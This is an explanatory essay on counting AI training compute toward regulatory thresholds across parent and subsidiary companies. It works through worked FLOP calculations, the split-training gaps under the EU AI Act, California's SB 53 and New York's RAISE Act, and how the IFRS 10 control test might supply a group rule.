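# Counting AI training compute across corporate groups: IFRS 10 control rules as a model

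## Compute thresholds and consolidated accounts

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform in training an AI model. A few AI laws set a compute threshold, and a developer whose model exceeds it takes on extra duties. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the EU AI Act and 10^26 in California's law on frontier models. But the developer may be several companies under one parent, and the threshold alone doesn't determine which companies' operations count toward the total.

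Accountants have long dealt with a similar problem. IFRS 10, the international accounting standard on consolidated accounts, sets a test for which companies a parent must include in its accounts as if they were all one company. The same test might be used to decide which companies' training compute to add together. No published proposal seems to use IFRS 10 this way, so anyone assessing the idea has to work from the standard's rules.

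### Counting operations

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts by repeatedly running data through the model. Most of the work is multiplying and adding floating-point numbers (a computer's version of decimals), so training compute, the total amount of this work, is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, distinguish this total from a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second and confusingly written as FLOP/s. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. The chip's rating is then more like the car's top speed.

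There are two standard ways to work out the total. One starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (word fragments) that the model processes in training. The 6 comes from counting what happens to one parameter for one token. Running the token through the model takes a multiplication and an addition, so 2 operations. Working backwards to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, so 4 more. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

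6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps the main public database of training compute, gives the same figure.

The other way starts from the hardware:

C = N · L · H · U

N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the utilisation, meaning the fraction of peak speed that the chips actually achieve on the training work. Heim and Koessler give a simple case. One Nvidia A100, with a peak of 312 trillion operations per second, performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. That assumes U = 1, which no real training run achieves. Take 10,000 A100s instead, run them for 90 days (7.776 million seconds) and put utilisation at 40%:

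10,000 × 7,776,000 × (3.12 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

This run stops just short of the EU's line. Three more days would take it over, and so would a utilisation of 45%.

The formulas should roughly agree, but they require different records, and inside a corporate group that difference matters more than the arithmetic. Whoever designed the run knows P and D, while N, L and U come from the logs of whoever operated the chips. If several companies operated them, somebody has to collect logs from each one.

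Outsiders usually have neither set of records, so they have to estimate compute from other information. Epoch AI used the hardware and the length of the run for GPT-4. For Mistral Large, it divided the reported cost by a cloud company's prices. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it inferred compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI tested it on models whose compute it already knew. Bachler (2026) warns in *AI leaders say they want transparency* that indirect estimates can be off by a factor of 30 or more, which is three times the tenfold gap between the EU's threshold and California's. Ritchie (2026) points out in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that developers know their own figures because they need them for regulatory reporting.

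### Why laws use this number

Legislators care about what a model can do, especially the harm it could cause, but they can't easily base a law on this because nobody knows it until the model has been built and tested. Training compute is a stand-in for these capabilities. Researchers have found that a model's prediction errors fall fairly smoothly as training compute rises, a pattern described by scaling laws. Practical abilities also improve, though less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, whose early, smaller versions could do almost no arithmetic before performance improved sharply at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

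A developer can also estimate the number before training starts, and an outsider, such as the company that rented out the chips, can check it afterwards. A run near the threshold costs millions of dollars, so the rule does not affect universities and small firms and needs no separate exemption for them. Heim and Koessler claim only that the threshold is a good first filter for picking out models to examine more closely, with other tests used to choose the safeguards.

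Parts of their paper are now out of date. It treats President Biden's Executive Order 14110, with its 10^26 threshold, as current law, but President Trump has since revoked it. It also recommends counting only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, because later fine-tuning usually adds around 1% more compute, and 14% in the largest case the paper mentions for a model of ordinary size. That advice is outdated too. Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that compute for reasoning training, a later phase that teaches models to work through problems at length, was growing about tenfold every three to five months. OpenAI's o1, probably built on GPT-4o with less than 10% extra training compute, scored 77% on a hard science test where GPT-4o scored 48%.

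In distillation, a small "student" model is trained to imitate a large "teacher", and most rules count only the student's training run. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. If one company in a group trains the teacher and another trains the student, the second company can be well under the threshold even though most of its model's ability comes from computation done by the first.

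The number is still useful as a filter. The same writers expect the most capable models to keep coming from the largest compute budgets, and a filter needs little more than that. But the measure is fairly crude, and it would remain so even with a precise rule for whose operations to count.

### How many models are over the line

Nobody outside the companies and a few regulators knows how many models meet the compute thresholds. Epoch AI's public list has 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it can't confidently rule out, but its newest entries date from around the middle of 2025, so the true number is at least 33 and probably much higher. The list has numerical estimates above 10^26 FLOP for only two models, Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. In a later summary, Epoch AI estimates the largest known training run, Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26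 FLOP.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave median estimates of 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Ritchie writes that half the models in the database, including almost every leading model of the past year, have no compute estimate, so it is hard to tell how accurate the forecasts are. Epoch AI's projection counts a base model and its later refinements as one model (DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count once), so a law that counted each release separately would produce a higher number for the same releases.

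### Three quantities that share a name

"Compute" can mean the operations that went into one model, the operations a company performs in a year, or the chips a company owns. People easily confuse these, and a rule for adding up compute across a corporate group gives very different results depending on which one it counts.

Thresholds such as 10^25 operations apply to the compute used to train a single model. The total covers the whole training run, regardless of when it starts or whether it spans two calendar years.

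A company's yearly total is much larger. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 peaks at roughly 10^15 operations per second in the number format common in training. At 40% utilisation, this fleet would perform about 2 × 10^28 operations in a year, some forty times as many as the largest known training run. Very little of this compute goes to the final training of any one model. In 2025 about half of OpenAI's compute served users, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments. Other developers work similarly. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes labs spending heavily on trials of training recipes before they commit to a large run.

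Some recent transparency proposals concern yearly totals. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company divides its compute among uses. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that all frontier companies report such a breakdown and that outside auditors verify it. These reports would cover a whole company, so applying a 10^25 threshold to them would make no sense. Every large developer would pass it many times over, regardless of which models it had trained.

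Counting chips owned is different again, because the owner and the user are often unrelated companies. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. A count based on ownership would therefore assign most of the world's training to cloud companies and almost none to two of the leading developers. Even where the owner and the developer belong to the same group, as with Google and Google DeepMind, the developer gets only part of the fleet. Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's part at 1.0 to 2.5 million H100 equivalents. Laws can still regulate capacity directly. Heim and Koessler mention that Biden's order separately required reporting of large computing clusters, whatever their owners used them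 for.

### Why parents consolidate

Each company is a legal person with its own assets, debts and accounts. A parent company can therefore make its own accounts look healthy by having a second company that it controls do the borrowing or take over a loss-making business, even though the underlying business and the people in charge stay the same. Consolidation prevents this by requiring the parent to publish accounts that treat the companies it controls as parts of itself.

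A parent is a company that controls at least one other company, called a subsidiary. The parent and all its subsidiaries form a group, which consolidated accounts present as "a single economic entity" (IAS Plus, *IFRS 10*). Control has a technical meaning, but for now it is enough to think of a parent that owns most of the votes in a subsidiary and uses them.

Suppose Alder owns 80% of Birch and other investors own the remaining 20%. Birch has assets of €100 million and debts of €80 million, so its equity (assets minus debts) is €20 million. Alder's own accounts show its stake in Birch as a single asset worth €16 million, 80% of that equity.

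| € million | Alder alone | Birch alone | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake in Birch | 16 | – | – |
| Other assets | 184 | 100 | 284 |
| Debts | 50 | 80 | 130 |
| Equity of the company's own shareholders | 150 | 20 | 150 |
| Non-controlling interest | – | – | 4 |

Alder's own accounts show debts of €50 million, while the consolidated accounts show €130 million. The consolidated figure includes all of Birch's debt, even though Alder owns only 80% of Birch, because Alder controls the whole company. The outside investors' share appears in a separate line within equity, the non-controlling interest, here 20% of €20 million. Losses are treated similarly. If Birch loses €10 million, the group reports the full loss and attributes €8 million to Alder's shareholders and €2 million to the outside investors.

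The group column omits the €16 million stake because including it alongside Birch's assets and debts would count the same thing twice. It omits loans and sales between the two companies for the same reason.

IFRS 10 dates from 2011 and has applied since 2013. Among other things, it replaced an older interpretation on special-purpose entities, which are companies with one narrow task. Parent companies had often used them to keep debts out of their own accounts.

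### Whose operations

Alder and Birch could also split the training of a model. Alder runs 10,000 A100s at 40% utilisation for 60 days, performing about 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and hands the half-trained model to Birch, which continues on the same number of chips for another 60 days. The finished model has taken 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25, although neither company has performed that many. Much as with the debt, no single company's records show the group's total.

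The analogy between debt and compute is imperfect. A debt always has a debtor, so Birch's €80 million is Birch's alone until somebody consolidates the accounts. Training operations leave a trace in the model as well as in the companies' logs, so a law can count everything that went into the model, whoever did the work. Under such a law, Alder and Birch gain nothing by splitting the training, and the total reaches 1.3 × 10^25 without an accounting rule. But a legal person still has to file the notification and pay any fine, and if that is Birch, it needs Alder's logs to know that it has crossed the threshold. A law that counts what a particular company has trained is harder to apply, because it needs a rule for when Alder's 6.5 × 10^24 also counts as Birch's.

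## How current AI laws treat companies in the same group

California and New York regulate a developer based on how much computing power it has used itself. Both states have a rule for treating several companies as one, but it applies to revenue, so it doesn't determine when Alder's computing operations count as Birch's. The EU AI Act applies its threshold to the model instead, so the difficulty there is finding a company that is responsible for the model.

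### California

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It creates two classes of developer (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A "frontier developer" has to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. A "large frontier developer" also has to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of any risk assessments of its internal use of its models.

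A frontier model is a broadly capable model trained using more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained such a model, or begun to, and "has used, or intends to use" at least that much computing power on it. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

An affiliate is a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, whether directly or through intermediaries. This includes parents, subsidiaries and sister companies, however long the chain between them. But the law's definitions don't specify what counts as control. A court could use the accounting meaning, which combines power over a company with exposure to its returns, or it could choose another.

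Suppose Birch trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and has $40 million in revenue, while Alder, which owns 80% of Birch and controls it, has $3 billion. Birch is a large frontier developer because Alder's revenue counts in full. It would also count in full if Alder owned 51%, much as all of Birch's debt would still appear in the consolidated accounts.

The revenue test leaves unclear whether sales between companies in the same group count. If Birch earns $300 million by selling access to its model to Alder, and Alder earns $300 million from outside customers, the two companies' revenues add up to $600 million. Consolidated accounts would show $300 million, because they omit sales within the group. The law's phrase "collectively had" could mean either figure, and the $500 million threshold falls between them.

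### Splitting a training run in California

Now suppose Alder trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and passes it to its affiliate Birch, which trains it further with another 6 × 10^25. The finished model has taken 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so it is a frontier model, but it is less clear whether it has a frontier developer.

If "has used" refers to each company's own operations, neither Alder nor Birch qualifies as a frontier developer, since each has used 6 × 10^25. California would then have a frontier model for which nobody has to publish a report or disclose an incident. The affiliate rule wouldn't help, because a company must be a frontier developer to count as a large frontier developer, so even a group with $100 billion in revenue would have neither set of duties.

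There is a decent argument for this reading. The legislature defined "affiliate" and used it in the revenue test, but left it out of the operations test a few lines earlier. Courts often treat such a difference as deliberate.

The case for covering Birch comes from a clause on later training. The computing power counted for a frontier model must include "the original training run" and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Alder did the original run, and Birch modified the resulting model. The definition of a frontier developer refers to the "technical specifications" in the definition of a frontier model, so the clause arguably applies there too. If so, Birch's total is 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and Birch is a frontier developer. Alder isn't, because its model had taken only 6 × 10^25 operations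 when Alder handed it over.

One could argue that the law also covers Alder. It applies to a person who "initiated the training" of a frontier model and intends to use enough computing power on it. If Alder planned the whole project and Birch only carried out the second half, Alder might count as using Birch's computing power, just as a developer that rents chips uses computing power that a cloud company operates. That argument depends on evidence of who directed the work.

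Letting Birch inherit Alder's operations, though, could also make frontier developers of companies that do very little training themselves. A startup might download an openly released model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and fine-tune it with 10^22. If the startup inherits the original run too, it becomes a frontier developer after adding about 1/30,000 of the original compute. The words "the person has used" would then have almost no effect, and the result would conflict with the legislature's stated aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier." Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, a law-firm analysis of nearly identical wording in New York, advises companies that fine-tune or otherwise materially modify frontier models to assess whether doing so brings them within the law, which suggests that the firm doesn't regard the point as settled.

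A court would therefore have trouble applying the law to Birch without also applying it to the startup. Counting only a company's own operations fits the sentence about the person better and excludes the startup, but it lets any group divide its training among subsidiaries. Ownership doesn't matter under either reading. If Alder's operations count toward Birch's total, that is because Birch modified Alder's model, and they would count in the same way if the two companies were unrelated.

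The order of the work matters more than the ownership. If Alder and Birch worked at the same time on a single training run, each supplying half the chips, Birch would have no "preceding" model to modify. A regulator would find the clause on later training much harder to apply, even though the model and the total compute would be the same.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider whether a person can tell before training that the law will apply, how complicated the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. "Affiliate" is not among the terms for review, but the department could recommend counting affiliates' computing operations in the test for a frontier developer. A parent could usually apply such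 a test in advance, since it can ask its subsidiaries what they plan to train. Outsiders would find the result harder to verify, because they would need to know who controls whom as well as how many operations each company performed.

### New York before and after the amendment

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act first defined large developers by spending. The New York State Senate's original bill applied the term "large developer" to a person that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) defines a frontier model as one that exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. According to Cooley, the law also covered models distilled from a frontier model.

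Governor Kathy Hochul signed that law on 19 December 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops the cost tests and the rule on distillation. It adopts California's definitions of affiliate, frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer almost word for word, including the $500 million revenue test.

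The old spending test was closer to training compute than revenue is, but it applied to one person at a time. If Alder and Birch had each spent $60 million training the same model, its $120 million cost would have passed the cost test, but neither company would have reached the $100 million spending threshold. The new test covers the whole group, but it measures revenue, which has little to do with training. A young company that spends $400 million training its first frontier model and has no revenue yet would have been a large developer under the original law, but under the amended law it is only a frontier developer unless its affiliates' revenue takes it over $500 million.

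The removal of the distillation rule also matters to groups. Under the original wording, a model that Birch distilled from Alder's frontier model was also a frontier model, though Birch still had to meet the spending test to become a large developer. Under the amended law, the distilled model is a frontier model only if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the definition does not expressly count the operations used to train Alder's model.

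Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* correctly includes affiliates in its summary of the new revenue test. The summary by Davis Polk, another law firm, mentions only the developer's own revenue, so a small subsidiary of a large company could wrongly conclude that it isn't a large frontier developer. New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but only from large frontier developers. Whether a subsidiary with little revenue faces those penalties therefore depends on its affiliates' revenue.

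New York's law may treat the split-training case differently. Unlike California's chapter on frontier AI, the New York State Senate's text defines "person", and the definition includes a joint venture and a "group of persons acting in concert". If Alder and Birch plan a training run together and each perform 6 × 10^25 operations, they may count as one person that has used 1.2 × 10^26 operations. That person would be a frontier developer whether Birch continued Alder's model or the two companies trained it side by side.

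"Acting in concert" is a test of cooperation rather than control. Two unrelated companies working together could meet it, while a parent and a subsidiary that run separate projects might not. It is uncertain how far the phrase can be relied on, because it comes at the end of a long list of legal forms, and the drafters may have wanted a broad definition without thinking of divided training runs. The act doesn't define the phrase or specify which member of such a group would publish the report or pay the fine.

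A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can make rules under it, so it might clear this up. Cooley notes that California gave its agency no comparable power. In March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws, which could affect both laws.

The office will also collect ownership information through disclosure statements, which large frontier developers must file and renew at least every two years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of the developer. If the company is publicly traded, the threshold is 50%. The statement would therefore omit a shareholder with 45% of a listed developer, although such a shareholder can sometimes control a company when many small investors hold the other shares.

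A bigger limitation is that only a company that already qualifies as a large frontier developer has to file this disclosure. If Alder and Birch each conclude that they fall below 10^26 operations, neither files, and the office gets no ownership data it could use to question their conclusion.

### The provider in the EU

The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. If its training has taken more than 10^25 operations in total, the Act presumes that it has "high-impact capabilities" and classifies it as a model with systemic risk. Its provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattack. The provider can contest the presumption but must supply the evidence.

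A company is responsible for such a model if it is the model's provider. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider is a person or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. A company can therefore be the provider without performing any of the training operations itself. If Alder commissions Birch to train a model with 2 × 10^25 operations and then releases it under Alder's name, Alder is the provider. The Commission gives essentially the same example.

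The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate the model's total training compute before the main training run begins and to keep monitoring it afterwards.

According to the Commission, when a consortium has several organisations develop a model for it and then places the model on the market, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself, depending on the case. Applying this rule still requires deciding which organisation is the coordinator. If three companies each contribute 4 × 10^24 operations, the model has taken 1.2 × 10^25 operations, and the coordinator may be responsible for all of them, even if it contributed only a third or none.

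These guidelines describe how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but they don't bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal information requests on 24 August.

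It is somewhat unclear whether the guidelines have changed. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives them two dates, 28 April and 18 July 2026, but describes the 2025 text. The European Commission's official page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), still listed only the 18 July 2025 version in early May 2026.

### When another company continues the training

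A model often goes through further training after its first large run. The European Commission treats all later work on the model by the provider, or by others "on behalf of" the provider, as part of the same model's lifecycle, and all the compute counts toward one total.

The rule changes when a separate company modifies the model for its own purposes. The Commission calls this company a downstream modifier and treats it as the provider of a new model only if it has changed the original significantly. As a rough test, the modification must have used more than a third as much compute as training the original model did. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) stresses that the one-third rule applies only to downstream actors, and that the original provider's later work always belongs to the original model.

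Suppose Alder trains and releases a model using 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold. Its subsidiary Birch then adds 2 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. Birch's addition is about 22% of the original compute, which is less than a third.

If Birch acted on Alder's behalf, its work counts toward Alder's model. Alder then provides a model with 1.1 × 10^25 operations and has to notify the Commission. If Birch acted for itself, Alder's model stays at 9 × 10^24 and Birch hasn't done enough to become a provider. No company then has a provider's duties for the resulting model, even though it is above the threshold.

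The result depends on how much Birch adds:

| Birch adds | Total | If Birch acts on Alder's behalf | If Birch acts for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × 10^24 | 9.5 × 10^24 | Below the threshold | Below the threshold |
| 2 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Alder answers for it | Nobody answers for it |
| 4 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 | Alder answers for it | Birch answers for it |

In the last row, Birch adds 44% of the original model's training compute and becomes the provider of the modified model. The modified model is over the threshold because the Commission also counts the compute used to train the inherited parameters. Birch can limit its documentation to its changes, but it takes on the duties for a model with systemic risk.

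The size of the gap is easy to work out. Write P for the parent's operations and S for the subsidiary's. When the subsidiary acts for itself, nobody answers for the finished model if

P ≤ 10^25, P + S > 10^25 and S ≤ P/3

The last two conditions can both hold only if P is above 7.5 × 10^24. With Alder's 9 × 10^24, the gap runs from 1 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^24 additional operations. A single handover can produce a model of at most about 1.33 × 10^25 operations, a third above the threshold, without a responsible provider.

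A group might be able to add more compute by passing the model through several companies. Suppose Birch adds 3 × 10^24, taking the model to 1.2 × 10^25, and a sister company then modifies Birch's version. If the sister compares its work with the model it received, it can add another 4 × 10^24 and stay within a third of that model's compute. The guidelines contain no rule for such a chain. The Commission would probably reject a chain that a group had arranged to avoid the threshold, because the one-third test is only indicative and the underlying question is whether the model's capabilities, generality or risk have changed significantly.

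A different threshold applies when a modifier neither knows nor can estimate how much compute the original model took. If the original isn't in the systemic-risk class, the threshold is a third of the 10^23 operations at which the Commission generally starts to consider a model general-purpose, or about 3.3 × 10^22. Birch's 2 × 10^24 is sixty times that, so an unrelated company that made the same modification without being able to find or estimate Alder's figure would become a provider. Birch can hardly claim not to know the figure when it can ask its own parent, so here its place in the group keeps it outside the rules.

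### Acting on a parent's behalf

The EU case therefore depends almost entirely on whether Birch acts on Alder's behalf, and the European Commission doesn't define that phrase. The Commission mentions in a footnote that control over the model's weights (its trained parameters) may be an important factor in deciding who has modified a model. For instance, a customer that fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service may never hold the weights.

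If Alder pays for the extra training, decides what it should achieve and releases the result under its own name, Birch is acting for Alder. If Birch receives a copy of the weights, chooses its own data and sells the result to its own customers under its own brand, it looks much more like a downstream modifier. Many groups will fall between these two clear cases. For example, a subsidiary may have its own brand and managers but follow a budget and product plan that its parent has approved.

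Alder's ownership of Birch doesn't by itself show that Birch acts on Alder's behalf, because a subsidiary can act for itself. A contractor that Alder doesn't own can also act on its behalf. The Commission hasn't treated control of a company as control of its model, though one could argue that a parent able to direct Birch's board can obtain the weights whenever it wants. Under a rule that followed consolidated accounts, Alder's control of Birch would be enough for Birch's 2 × 10^24 operations to count, whatever name was on the product.

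Suppose Alder passes its partly trained model to Birch without releasing it, and Birch finishes the model and puts it on the market under its own name. Birch might then be the provider of the whole model, because it had Alder develop the first stage, and would have to report 1.1 × 10^25 operations. But a company can also place a model on the market by supplying it to another company in the EU in the course of business. If the transfer to Birch counts as such a supply, Alder has its own model of 9 × 10^24 operations and Birch is a modifier again. None of the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market involves a transfer between companies in the same group.

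The gap closes when the companies divide the work more evenly. In the earlier example, where each company performed about 6.5 × 10^24 operations, Birch performed as many as the original training took, far more than a third. If Birch acted for itself, it is the provider of the modified model, and if it acted for Alder, Alder is. Either way, one of them must notify the Commission. Under the narrow reading of California's law, by contrast, an even split lets a group perform the most operations without being covered, because two companies can each perform almost 10^26 without either becoming a frontier developer.

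### The same undertaking

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act, and one change refers to corporate groups. The AI Office already supervised general-purpose models. It also had a role in supervising AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, when the same provider had developed both the system and its underlying model. The recitals to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) state that the Office should also supervise a system when its developer and the model's developer are different companies within the same undertaking. Recitals explain a law's purpose but don't themselves create obligations, so the operative article matters more.

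That article, the new Article 75(1), gives the AI Office exclusive competence where the same provider developed the model and the system, or where the work was done "by providers forming part of the same undertaking as that provider". The wording is close to the recital's. "Undertaking" is a competition-law term that can cover several legally separate companies. The amending regulation doesn't add a definition of it to the AI Act.

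When Alder develops a model and Birch builds a chatbot on it, the AI Office will now normally supervise the chatbot if the two companies form one undertaking. National authorities remain responsible for some systems, including those for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. The Office can also supervise a deployer (an organisation that uses the system), but only if the deployer is the provider or belongs to the same undertaking, so an unrelated business that uses Birch's chatbot stays under national supervision.

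Article 75(1) determines who supervises. It doesn't change which operations count, the 10^25 threshold or the definition of a provider, and it doesn't make Birch act on Alder's behalf. Legislators had the word "undertaking" available and didn't write a group rule for training compute here, but that is fairly weak evidence that they didn't want one. The EU threshold already counts by model, so a group rule would matter mainly in cases like the 2 × 10^24 addition. In that case, the AI Office could supervise both Alder's model and Birch's chatbot and still have no provider to hold responsible for the modified model between them.

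## The IFRS 10 control test

California's law relies on the word "control" without defining it. IFRS 10 defines it at length, with sixteen numbered examples. Under the IASB's *International Financial Reporting Standard 10 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2011) (the IASB is the International Accounting Standards Board, which writes the IFRS rules), an investor controls a company if and only if it has all of the following:

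- power over the company, meaning existing rights that let it direct the activities that significantly affect the company's returns
- exposure, or rights, to variable returns from its involvement with the company
- the ability to use its power to affect the amount of those returns.

"Investor" is a loose word here. A party can control a company through contracts without owning a single share.

### What the test replaced

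Before 2013, companies applied two rules on control. IAS 27 defined control as the power to govern a company's financial and operating policies so as to benefit from its activities. SIC-12, the interpretation on special-purpose entities, put more weight on who bore the risks and received the rewards. Under SIC-12, having a right to most of the benefits or keeping most of the risks was a sign of control.

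Companies disagreed about which rule applied to which entity, and the IASB's *Basis for Conclusions on IFRS 10 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2011) explains that the numerical test encouraged companies to avoid the rules. A bank could try to keep a vehicle out of its accounts by holding slightly less than half of the risk. The financial crisis that started in 2007 showed how little investors knew about the risks in such vehicles, and the G20 leaders and others asked the IASB to review the rules.

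The IASB replaced both rules with one test for every kind of company and deliberately left out any percentage that would determine control by itself. This matters for compute laws because a threshold of 10^26 operations already gives companies just above it a reason to restructure to avoid it, and a group rule with a fixed 50% ownership cutoff would make that easy.

### Which activities matter

The analysis starts with the company's purpose and design: why it exists, which risks it was meant to carry and how it makes decisions. This is usually quick for a company with ordinary shares, because whoever holds most of the votes controls it unless another arrangement changes how decisions are made. It takes longer when votes cover only administrative matters and contracts govern everything else, as in many special-purpose companies. Helping to set up a company isn't enough for control, because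 those involved may have no say afterwards.

The next step is to identify the relevant activities, which are those that significantly affect the company's returns. The IASB's examples include buying and selling goods, choosing assets, arranging funding, and researching and developing new products. Typical decisions about these activities include setting budgets and appointing senior managers.

Sometimes two parties each direct a different relevant activity. In the standard's first example, two investors form a company around a medical product. One makes all the decisions about developing the product and getting it approved, and the other makes all the decisions about manufacturing and marketing it. The investor whose activities affect returns the most has power. To identify that investor, they consider what drives the product's profit margin, how uncertain approval is, and who controls the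 product once development succeeds. The accounting firm BDO's guide *IFRS Accounting Standards in Practice* (2024) points out that the example doesn't conclude which investor has power.

The IASB knew that picking one activity could be artificial, but it required a choice because a parent could otherwise avoid consolidation by giving another party authority over one part of the business. The party with power is the one that "looks most like the party that controls the investee". The exception is joint control, where the key decisions need unanimous consent and neither party consolidates.

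### Rights that count

Power means the current ability to direct a company's relevant activities, whether or not the holder uses it. A shareholder that holds 70% of the votes but never attends a meeting still has power, even if the owner of the other 30% attends every one. The IASB considered requiring an unassailable legal right instead, which would have taken less judgement to apply. It decided against this because investors could then have left companies they controlled in practice out of their consolidated accounts.

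Only substantive rights count, meaning those the holder has the practical ability to exercise. A right may not be substantive if exercising it would trigger a heavy financial penalty, if a law prohibits foreign ownership, or if no other manager is able to take over.

Power also depends on timing. The IASB describes a company whose shareholders can change its policies only at a meeting, which takes at least 30 days to call. An investor with a binding contract to buy a majority of the shares in 25 days already has power, because the current shareholders can't change the policies before the purchase goes through. If the purchase is six months away, the buyer doesn't yet have power, because the current shareholders have time to call a meeting first.

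Protective rights guard the holder's interests against fundamental changes or in exceptional circumstances, without letting the holder run the business. For example, a lender may be able to stop a borrower from taking on much more risk, or unusually large capital spending may need a minority shareholder's approval. These rights don't give their holder power or prevent anyone else from having it. But a right to block ordinary decisions about the relevant activities can prevent another party from having control, even if its holder can't initiate anything.

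### Control without a majority

An investor can have power with less than half of the votes. The standard has five examples that turn on how the remaining votes are held:

| Investor's votes | Other shareholders | Does the investor have power? |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | Thousands, none above 1% | Yes |
| 45% | Two with 26% each, three with 1% each | No |
| 45% | Eleven with 5% each | The votes alone don't settle it |
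| 40% | Twelve with 5% each, but the investor can appoint and remove management | Yes |
| 35% | Three with 5% each, the rest tiny; turnout is 75% | No |

The investor with 48% has a majority of the votes cast whenever turnout is below 96%, and turnout is very unlikely to be higher when the other shareholders are thousands of small holders with no arrangement to act together. The investor with 45% loses whenever the two holders of 26% each vote together against it. In the last example, the investor's 35% of all votes is about 47% of the votes cast, so it needs another shareholder's support to win, even if it has always had that support so far.

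The case with eleven shareholders is harder because ten of them would have to combine to outvote the investor, which is possible but takes some organising. The investor then has to look at other evidence, such as whether it dominates the nomination of directors or whether the two companies have the same chief executive. It also considers whether the company depends on the investor for money or technology, but this carries less weight. If the answer is still unclear, the investor doesn't control the company. A compute law with the same default would leave a company's operations out of the group's total whenever the evidence was inconclusive.

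Votes that an investor could acquire also matter if the right to acquire them is substantive. An investor with 40% of the votes and a usable option over another 20% probably has power already. But if the option's price is too high for anyone to sensibly pay, the option makes no difference. In another IASB example, an investor owns a third of a company's shares and holds some of the company's debt, which it can convert to reach 60%. The conversion price is somewhat unattractive, but the investor would gain by combining the company's business with its own, so the IASB concludes that the investor has power.

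### Returns and agents

Variable returns include dividends, fees, changes in the value of shares and losses on guarantees. They also include benefits that other investors don't get, such as cost savings or access to proprietary knowledge. Even fixed interest on a bond counts as variable, because the borrower might default. An investor doesn't have to receive most of the returns, so nearly every corporate parent satisfies this part of the test.

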